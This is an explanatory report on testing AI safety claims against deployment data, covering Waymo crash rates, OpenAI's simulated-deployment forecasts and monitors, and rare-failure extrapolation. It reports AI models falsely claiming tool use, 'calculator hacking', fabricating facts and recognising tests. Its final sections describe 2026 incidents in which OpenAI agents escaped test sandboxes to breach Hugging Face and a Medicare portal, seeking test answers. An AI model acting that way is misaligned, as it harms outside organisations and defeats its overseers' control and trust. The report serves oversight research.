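To get comparable figures, Waymo raised the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also has to count crashes the same way for both rates. American drivers had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that counts each of its own vehicles in a crash has to compare itself with the second figure, or its cars will look much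 worse than they are.

Even within one city, a comparison with human drivers depends on where those humans drive. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, found a crash rate 35% below the human one in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies measured different outcomes over different periods, and they also used different human drivers for comparison. IIHS used drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Waymo's human rate for injury crashes in San Francisco, 6.71 per million miles, is higher than the IIHS human rate for all police-reported crashes across its four cities. Waymo's choice is probably fairer to its cars, because dense districts are harder to drive in.

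Neither comparison covers motorways. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, so the results do not show how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter. The results are also of little use for comparing deaths alone, because at the 2013 American rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles.

Insurance claims provide a separate check, because the people who were hit have a reason to file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a comparison over 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent. Still, police reports, insurance claims and federal crash files have different faults, and it would be surprising if all of them overstated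 Waymo's safety by so much.

This evidence supports only the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver in the places where they operate. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo does not treat the comparison as proof that its cars are safe enough, and makes that argument in a separate safety case.

### An evaluation contract for the imaginary assistant

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret operational data. The contract states the claim and the assumptions that connect the records to that claim, and it sets one requirement for each mismatch. A fifth requirement, governance, covers who controls the evidence. The contract is untested, and Lin and colleagues present it as a way to expose assumptions rather than remove uncertainty. They designed it to compare systems, but it also suits a claim with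 a fixed limit.

For the claim that at most 10 of every 100,000 replies falsely report tool use, the contract might look like this:

| Requirement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Construct | A reply counts if an ordinary reader would conclude that a tool ran and the log shows no such call. "I looked into it" counts if the user had asked for a search. Misreporting a real search does not count. |
| Exposure | All replies from version 1 in its first three months. The developer also reports the rate among replies that mention a tool. |
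| Domain | The public chat product, in every language, including conversations with attached files. The result does not apply to business customers. |
| Capture | The system logs every tool call. Each week a grader checks a new random sample, people check every flag, and planted false reports show how many the grader misses. The developer publishes the number of replies it did not retain. |
| Governance | An outside auditor draws the sample and grades part of it again. The developer fixes the definitions before release and publishes every change. |

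As in a trial, settling these entries in advance stops the developer from choosing more convenient ones later. Comparing the assistant with a rival would require using the same entries for both. If the rival's developer counted only explicit false statements, it would report a lower rate even if the rival misled users just as often.

The developer has to write the contract early, because some evidence cannot be recovered later. If the assistant does not log its tool calls from the first day, nobody can find out afterwards which searches it ran.

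The domain entry in this contract does not cover the business version, so a hospital that uses that version would need its own contract, based on its own logs.

### Reports that the developer does not control

Users and researchers sometimes find faults that the developer's graders miss. Longpre pointed out in 2025 that people who find ordinary security holes have established ways to report them, some legal protection, and often a reward; Google alone had paid $12 million in a year. People who found other kinds of AI flaw had almost none of this, and tended to keep quiet, email a single company or post the flaw on social media.

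Longpre and his colleagues want a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a system that passes each report to every company affected. Sharing reports matters because the same trick may work on several companies' models.

A single outside report cannot refute a claim about a rate, because nobody knows how many conversations the person who filed it tried first. The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking for problems and how easy it is to report them. A developer that opens a good reporting channel may therefore receive more complaints even if its product has improved.

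Incident databases, which collect public reports of harm from AI, have the same difficulty. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to supply the missing exposure for self-driving cars by dividing incidents in the AI Incident Database by the miles that companies drove autonomously in California. The result is 1.67 incidents per million miles. The human rate is about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but the two rates are hard to compare because the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses, while the autonomous miles come only from California. The human figure also counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles. The paper urges caution about the comparison, and its estimates of the trend over time are too uncertain to show whether incidents are becoming more or less common.

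Some laws require AI companies to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours.

These laws may alert regulators to severe events that a company would prefer to keep quiet. They will not produce a failure rate for everyday harms, such as a false report of a search, because those fall far below the reporting thresholds. NHTSA's order on automated cars had a much lower threshold. Researchers had to deal with hundreds of reports of minor damage such as scratched bumpers, but they also had enough cases to calculate a rate. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold closer to the one for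 police reports, which will save researchers work but make figures from before and after the change harder to compare.

### Whether telemetry is still the developer's own evidence

A sceptic could call telemetry another form of internal validation, since the developer keeps the logs, runs the grader and decides what to publish. This is largely true of OpenAI's mental health estimates. Their one advantage over a test is that the developer did not write the conversations, but it can still shape the result through its definitions and exclusions.

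Waymo's figures also come from the company, but outsiders can check much more of them. Federal law requires the crash reports, and Waymo publishes a list of the ones it counted, along with its mileage in each area. The police hold separate records of serious crashes. This allowed Teoh and colleagues to use their own method, and they still found a large reduction. But they relied on Waymo's mileage, and two of them had earlier worked with Waymo staff on guidelines for such studies, so the check was not completely independent.

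A legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee that companies will report them honestly. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise failed to report the crash fully, and NHTSA later imposed a consent order on the company. Regulators had a good chance of learning the truth because a crash leaves a victim, witnesses and damage, but when an AI assistant claims to have run a search that it never ran, the only proof may be in the developer's log.

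The developer therefore has to let outsiders examine that log and tell them how many conversations it excluded, and why. As in other audits, the outsiders should draw the sample themselves. They should also regrade some of the replies without seeing the developer's labels, since people tend to agree with a label they can see.

Improving a grader can change what counts as a failure, so the measured failure rate can change even when the product has not. The developer can separate the two effects by running the old and new graders on the same replies. If the old grader flags 12 failures per 100,000 replies and the new one flags 8, the drop of a third comes entirely from the grader, and the developer should not report it as progress.

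## Checking pre-release forecasts against what happens after release

A developer can turn a safety claim into a forecast by publishing, before release, the rate it expects its grader to measure in real use. It freezes the grader before release, uses it to measure the actual rate afterwards, and publishes the forecast's error.

Suppose the developer of the imaginary assistant predicts that 6 of every 100,000 replies from version 1 will falsely report a search or other tool use. If the rate measured after release is 7, readers learn that version 1 stayed within its limit of 10 and that the developer's forecasting method worked once. If it is 25, they learn that the claim was false and that they should discount the developer's next forecast. Usage data can't contradict an ordinary test score like this, because the score isn't a prediction about use.

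### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, using deployment simulation to produce the forecasts. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y, and keep everything that came before each message.
2. Have the candidate model, X, write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
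3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze a grader for each kind, and use the rate in the simulated replies as the forecast.
5. After releasing X, run the same graders on its real replies and compare the results.

X → Y denotes a simulation in which model X replies in conversations that people had with model Y. In 5.4 → 5.2, for example, GPT-5.4 continues conversations that people had with GPT-5.2. For a type of misbehaviour c, the simulated rate r_c(X → Y) is the estimate of r_c(X), the rate when people use X.

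The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation doesn't show how users would respond or how the conversation would continue. Simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It tracked 11 categories of harmful content and nine of other behaviour, such as lying about tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its predictions, filing them and its analysis plan with an outside registry before looking at the results.

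### Three hypotheses and three sets of results

The team registered three hypotheses:

- Simulation predicts GPT-5.4's rates better than simply assuming that they will equal GPT-5.2's.
- Simulation predicts them better than OpenAI's deliberately hard test prompts do. To turn those test scores into rates, the team fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

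For the first two, the team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If p is the forecast rate and q is the observed rate, the score is:

score = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better, and the best possible forecast is p = q. The team averaged the difference in scores between the two methods over all the categories. It then recalculated that average for every possible combination of signs on the differences, to see how often chance alone would produce an average at least as favourable to simulation. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and 24 of them produced such an average in the final comparison with the hard prompts, a p-value of 0.0469.

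That result followed an earlier one. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The team says none of its members looked at the real rates until the next day. It then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison.

| Forecasts | When the team fixed them | Better than GPT-5.2's rates? | Better than hard prompts? |
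|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 6 March, before release | No support (p = 0.642) | No clear support (p = 0.135) |
| Improved simulation | 20 April, after release but before seeing the real rates | No clear support (p = 0.199) | Yes (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected comparison | After seeing the real rates | No support (p = 0.6567) | Yes (p = 0.0469) |

The forecasts actually made before release therefore did not clearly beat either alternative. The April forecasts deserve some credit because the team had not seen the outcomes. But GPT-5.4 had by then been in public use for more than six weeks, so the team could have heard about its faults in other ways. Williams and colleagues accept that the final result against the hard prompts is not confirmatory.

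Both corrections made the researchers' own method look worse. One fixed a data-entry error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. That error alone had made simulation look better on average than assuming no change.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so it did not refute the third hypothesis. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, and the team assumed that its audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. The only evidence for that assumption is one retrospective test, which showed that the audit would have found calculator hacking (passing off a browser calculation as a search) before OpenAI released GPT-5.1.

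### How close the forecasts came

The study's most impressive forecast was for the rate of lying about tools. It was within 5% of the real rate, which was about three times GPT-5.2's. A developer with that forecast would have had time to fix the problem before release.

Other forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much less accurate:

| Category (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
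|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction for a safety claim.

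Across all three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate strongly, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from model to model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for forecasting by simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Both methods had a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

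Simulation is most useful when a rate changes a lot. Its forecast came closer than the old rate to the rate observed after release in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in only three of the nine more stable categories. This is an advantage because developers mainly need warning of large changes, but they can't know beforehand which rates will change.

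Williams and colleagues also checked whether each method predicted the direction of change. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a type of harmful content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they drew no unsafe answers from any of the models and so predicted no change. Excluding extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7.

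The scoring rule also affects the verdict, because common misbehaviour counts for much more than rare misbehaviour. Simulation's gain on lying about tools was about 70 times its gain on extremism, but its loss on fabricated facts was enough to cancel the gain on lying about tools. A regulator who cares most about extremism or the sexualisation of children would need to weight the categories differently and set those weights before release.

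### The largest miss

The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, about 85% lower than GPT-5.2's rate. The actual rate was 35.2, triple GPT-5.2's rate. Over 100 million replies, a developer would have expected 1,700 cases but seen 35,200.

To find the source of such errors, the team ran another simulation, 5.4 → 5.4, in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies in its own real conversations. If the artificial set-up were perfect, this would reproduce the real rate. Any difference is environment error, caused for example by a simulated search tool that behaves differently from the real one. The difference between 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4 comes from the conversations, because people used the two models at different times and in different ways. The two errors multiply:

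forecast ÷ real rate = (5.4 → 5.4 ÷ real rate) × (5.4 → 5.2 ÷ 5.4 → 5.4)

With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product, and say they have since fixed this. Measuring how much the fix helped will require forecasts for later models.

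The two errors can also cancel. If the environment halves the rate of a misbehaviour and the choice of conversations doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck, and the next forecast may be wrong. A developer should therefore publish both errors.

OpenAI can look for environment error before a release. Before forecasting GPT-5.4, it could run 5.2 → 5.2 and compare the result with GPT-5.2's known rates. A large difference would show that the set-up needed repair. A small difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a new model may use its tools in ways that expose a fault the old model never triggered.

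Conversation error is harder to remove because nobody has the new model's conversations before release. Using only the most recent conversations with the old model might help, but not much if a new feature attracts different users or requests.

### Whether the model recognises the simulation

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type. It labelled only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as tests.

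The model also reasoned about oversight much less often in simulations than in traditional tests. A monitor found such reasoning in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76.0% of transcripts from traditional tests. The rate in simulations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

Some of those traditional tests were easy to spot because they used exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". OpenAI's hard prompts also come from real conversations, so this comparison doesn't show that simulation is harder to recognise than those prompts. A more capable model might also notice signs of simulation that GPT-5.2 missed.

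Tools are the hardest part to make realistic. An agent that edits code may call tools hundreds of times, and each result can depend on files or services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could use the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A second model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of each task and guessed which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, almost the 50% expected from random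 guessing.

That result is encouraging, but the judge and the imitator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. The sample also included only tasks where OpenAI had the complete code. Rates of misbehaviour were similar in real and simulated GPT-5.4 tasks. The study gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but no later measurements to check them against.

### Forecasts by outsiders

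Outsiders cannot normally replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to earlier OpenAI models and agreed to share what they wrote. One team had newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with ChatGPT's real rates.

Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They are useful for a rough check of a developer's figures, especially since WildChat is free and anyone can repeat the test.

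WildChat would be a poor way to check the imaginary assistant. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to agents, including lying about tools. WildChat contains few such tasks. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

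Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge might favour OpenAI's models and that the company might in effect be grading itself. A second judge ranked the models almost identically, but it was also from OpenAI. Because only OpenAI has compared WildChat forecasts with its private data, nobody knows how well those forecasts predict the behaviour of other companies' models in use.

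### When a test score can replace a live test

Developers often change an assistant's instructions or search tool without changing the model. Running an A/B test for every change is slow, so they would like to rely on offline scores, which come from stored tasks instead of live users. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines when this is reasonable.

Even if the grader agrees with people about individual replies, the developer still needs to know whether changes that raise the offline score also improve the result for users. Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate measures. A blood marker may be higher in patients who live longer, but a drug that raises it may not prolong anyone's life. Researchers therefore look at many past trials to see whether a drug's effect on the marker predicted its effect on survival. Schultzberg proposes analyzing past product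 changes in the same way.

In the paper's example, an AI agent answers customer support requests, and the company has records of 200 earlier changes with both offline and live results. If a new change raises the offline score by x percentage points, the best estimate of its effect on the share of requests resolved is:

expected live gain = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The true gain varies around this estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. An offline gain of 2.94 points gives an expected live gain of 0.28 points, with a 10% chance that the change does not help. A company that accepts this risk would release any change with an offline gain of at least 2.94 points. It would drop changes that lower the offline score by 3.02 points or more, since these have at most a 10% chance of helping. It would need a live test for the rest, about 80% of all changes.

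This calculation assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution and that the new change resembles the old ones. Mixing different kinds of change can create a misleading relationship between the offline score and live results. If new models tend to improve both and rewritten instructions tend to worsen both, the offline score will seem to predict live results even if it doesn't help distinguish a good rewrite from a bad one.

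A biased grader can reverse a result. In one of the paper's examples, a change improves the quality of replies by 2 points, but the grader is 3 percentage points less likely to recognise a good reply written in the new style. The measured effect is a loss of 0.25 points, and testing on more tasks makes that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, with a language model rating how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Differences in these ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The rule would have required an offline gain of 134 points on a scale that allows only 100, so every headline went to a live test. The ratings' poor predictive power is unsurprising because clarity and clicks are different goals, but the result shows that the rule can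 prevent reliance on a score that does not predict the outcome.

A good rule can stop working without anyone noticing. Once a company releases high-scoring changes without live tests, it no longer learns whether they help. Its staff may then find ways to raise the score without helping customers.

Schultzberg simulated this problem. After the score stopped predicting live results properly, 31% of the changes released on the score alone failed to help, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. Monitoring the changes that still went to live tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs. When the company also ran live tests on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released on the score alone, it found the problem in 96% of runs.

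The selection has to be random, because releases that managers picked themselves would not show how the rule performs overall.

Unlike in this example, checking a claim about an assistant's false reports of tool use takes no comparison group, so the developer can measure the rate after every major release. For small changes made several times a week, the developer could let an auditor pick a random share for a full check after the decision to release them. The outcome measured after release must also be the harm in question. A rule based on user approval might have allowed the release of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

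OpenAI has tested its forecasts on only three releases, far fewer than the 200 changes in the support example. The 20 categories add some information, but one fault in the simulation can distort many of them at once. This record is too short to justify releasing a model based on a forecast alone.

### What miss should void a claim

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes an early forecast from the simulation that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or about 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. OpenAI expected the real violation rate to be lower because the forecast left out its other safeguards, but the study later measured 63.4 per 100,000.

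There were 36% more violations than forecast, even though the forecast and actual percentages of compliant replies were almost identical, at 99.95% and 99.94%. The comparison is rough because the team changed its methods in between, but it shows why developers should publish failure rates as well as success rates.

OpenAI used these forecasts mainly to look for large deteriorations, and said it would have investigated if it had found worse ones. A developer can decide in advance what forecast rate would delay a release and how large a forecast error would make it withdraw a claim, but OpenAI didn't name either.

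For the imaginary assistant, the measured rate should decide whether the claim stands. If an auditor checks 300,000 independent replies with an accurate grader, the possible results include these:

| False reports found | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval | Claim of at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 3.6 to 9.5 | Stands |
| 30 | 10 | 6.7 to 14.3 | Undecided, so the auditor checks more replies |
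| 45 | 15 | 10.9 to 20.1 | Void |

The size of a forecasting error matters for the developer's claim about the next version. If the developer had forecast a rate of 1 for version 1 and the auditor measured 6, version 1 would still be within its limit. But the forecasting method would have been wrong by a factor of six, so a forecast of 3 for version 2 would provide little reassurance.

A developer can use the accuracy of its past forecasts to set a safety margin. GPT-5.4's real rate was no more than four times the forecast in 19 of the 20 categories. With that record, a developer would need a forecast of 2.5 or less to claim with roughly 95% confidence that the real rate will be no more than 10. This is only a rough guide, because the record comes from a single release. In the twentieth category, the real rate was 21 times the forecast, far outside this margin.

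### Who should hold the forecast

OpenAI's team filed its predictions with the Open Science Framework, an outside registry that records when researchers submit a plan. The paper also reports the results for all three versions, including the unfavourable first one. Without this, readers would not know that the best result came from a simulation the team had changed after release. OpenAI's announcement of the study calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered but doesn't mention the change.

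Even with a registry, the order of events can be unclear. The paper reports that the first registration was on 6 March, before release, but the system card is dated 5 March. The measurement period was to start seven days after release and began on 12 March, which also suggests release on the 5th. Time zones may explain the discrepancy, and one day would hardly have been enough to collect useful results. But requiring the developer to give an auditor the forecast before releasing the model would remove the doubt.

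The developer should give the auditor the predicted number along with the grader and its instructions, the rules for choosing conversations, the measurement dates and the result that would void the claim, as in an evaluation contract. If the developer later finds a mistake, it can add a corrected forecast, and the auditor should score both the original and the corrected version.

The auditor also needs to draw the sample of real replies. In the study, OpenAI made the forecasts, held the conversation data and graded the outcomes, so readers have to trust that nobody on the team looked at the results early. OpenAI did make corrections that weakened its own case, which is a reason to think it reported honestly.

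If a grader misses the same failures before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are too low, and honest reporting doesn't fix this. Suppose the assistant's real rate of false reports is 10 per 100,000 and the grader catches 60% of them. A perfect simulation would give a forecast of 6 per 100,000, and the measurement in real use would also be 6. The developer could announce that its forecast was exactly right, but the match would show only that the grader was consistent.

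In the study, a GPT-5 model graded both the simulated and the real replies. It relied partly on the chain of thought to identify misaligned behaviour. If a later model stopped writing down that it was inventing a fact, the forecast and the measured rate could both fall even if users received just as many invented facts. To detect this, someone outside the company has to check a sample of the replies by other means, such as comparing them with the log of tool calls or looking up the facts.

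## Rare disasters and harm before release

A developer can check a forecast of false tool reports after release because users will run into enough of them to count. Counting cases after release works badly for a harm so grave that the first case would be a disaster. It also misses harm that a model does inside the company before release, during training or testing.

### Failures too rare to sample

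Suppose the imaginary assistant can also carry out tasks on a hospital's computers, and that once in 10 million conversations it wipes a ward's patient records. The chance that a random sample of 1 million conversations contains no such failure is:

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

The developer of this dangerous assistant would therefore have about a 90% chance of reporting a clean sample. A safe assistant would always produce one, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. Someone who started at even odds should now think the assistant is 52% likely to be safe. By the rule of three, the developer would need 30 million clean conversations to support a bound of one in 10 million. Over 100 million conversations, the dangerous assistant would wipe records about ten times.

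Even OpenAI's search for new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations had a detection threshold about 300 times as high. Williams and colleagues still consider traditional stress tests crucial for rarer risks.

### Near misses and precursors

A precursor is an event that could lead to a disaster, and a near miss is one that stopped short of harm. Both are more common than the disaster itself, so a developer can count them and calculate:

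rate of disasters = rate of precursors × chance that a precursor ends in disaster

Suppose the assistant tries to delete records without permission in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and a safeguard blocks 99 of every 100 attempts. That gives one disaster in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million would contain about ten attempts, enough to estimate the rate of attempts at between about 5 and 18 per million. The developer can test the safeguard separately by planting 300 attempts. If it blocks them all, it probably lets through at most 1%. Multiplying the two upper limits gives a bound of about 1.8 disasters in 10 million conversations. Establishing the same bound by counting disasters alone would take about 17 million conversations without one.

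The calculation assumes that every route to the disaster passes through the precursor, and that the planted attempts resemble real ones. A more capable model may find a route the developer didn't count. An attacker who discovers the one attempt in 100 that works will repeat it, so the average success rate no longer matters. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents told one another what they had discovered.

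The developer also has to notice the precursors. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that its Astra model's chain of thought reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than the previous model's did. If a developer switched to such a model and then recorded fewer precursors, the model might be safer or the monitor might be missing more of them.

Public records of near misses are sparse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes occurred in real use. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 and an OpenAI blog post the other three. This split probably reflects what each company publishes more than how its models behave. The documents often give few details, which makes the incidents hard to grade. A list like this can show which precursors to look for, but not how often they occur, which the calculation needs.

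### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer it once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened. They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. The method has five steps:

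1. Draw a test set, such as 1,000 prompts, from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
2. Estimate p for each prompt, either by generating many replies or from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
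5. Extend the line to estimate the worst prompt in a much larger set.

On this line, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. After two more tenfold increases it falls to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should work about 2% of the time. A tester who generated one reply to each of the original 1,000 prompts would very probably have seen no failure.

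Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. Forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Forecasts of misuse across 90,000 prompts, based on 900 prompts, were that accurate 86% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

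The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Many of these errors were between two tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. But a tiny probability can matter when people send billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when each prompt rarely produces one.

In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers generated 100 or more replies per prompt and looked for useful instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. The researchers also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, but only on synthetic multiple-choice questions, which may not predict what a model does in an open-ended task.

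The forecast mainly assumes that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. Attackers who learn from each refusal violate this assumption, as do users who bring new kinds of work to a more capable model. The forecast also assumes that the fitted line stays straight when extended to larger deployments. Jones and colleagues studied deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test set. To forecast the worst of 10 million prompts without exceeding that ratio, a developer would need at least 10,000 test prompts.

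They suggest continuing the measurement after release. If the highest elicitation probability in live traffic is rising, the developer gets a warning before the first failure. Real prompts also gradually replace the ones the developer had to guess.

### Two incidents inside OpenAI

Extrapolating to a million users does not cover harm that occurs before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running the models left their isolated test environment and broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

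The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in testing. But in training runs that began in May, agents had already started to communicate with one another and reach the internet without permission.

In June, another internal OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

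This agent was in either training or testing, but the public accounts do not show which. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had added precautions to its training environments. His statement suggests that the agent was in training but does not prove it.

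| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Internal testing | Internal training or testing |
| Unauthorised access | From about 10 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| When OpenAI knew | Alert on 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August |
| When the affected organisation knew | By 16 July, from its own investigation; OpenAI's role by 21 July | OpenAI emailed on 10 September; staff read the message on 11 September |
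| When the public knew | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose model was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Australian government's systems missed the breach there, and the prime minister said investigators would also ask why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

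OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the Medicare breach to tell the agency. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that it should have given notice sooner, even with partial information, and that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

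A safety claim about ChatGPT would have covered neither incident. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make such compromises more than 100 times less likely. The company had left its usual protections off to find out what the models could do. A model can therefore be dangerous during testing before release even if it is fairly safe in the public product.

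### Which outside checks could have helped

OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. An auditor could have exposed this gap by asking OpenAI to list every workload in which models use tools and say whether each had a monitor. Such a request requires much less access than studying the model itself.

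OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It concluded this afterwards, and had used what it learned from the incident to improve a monitor for its investigation, so this is probably a favourable test. Planted violations that OpenAI's staff had not seen would give better evidence. METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's monitoring, but their test began on 21 July, after the breach, which was too late to help.

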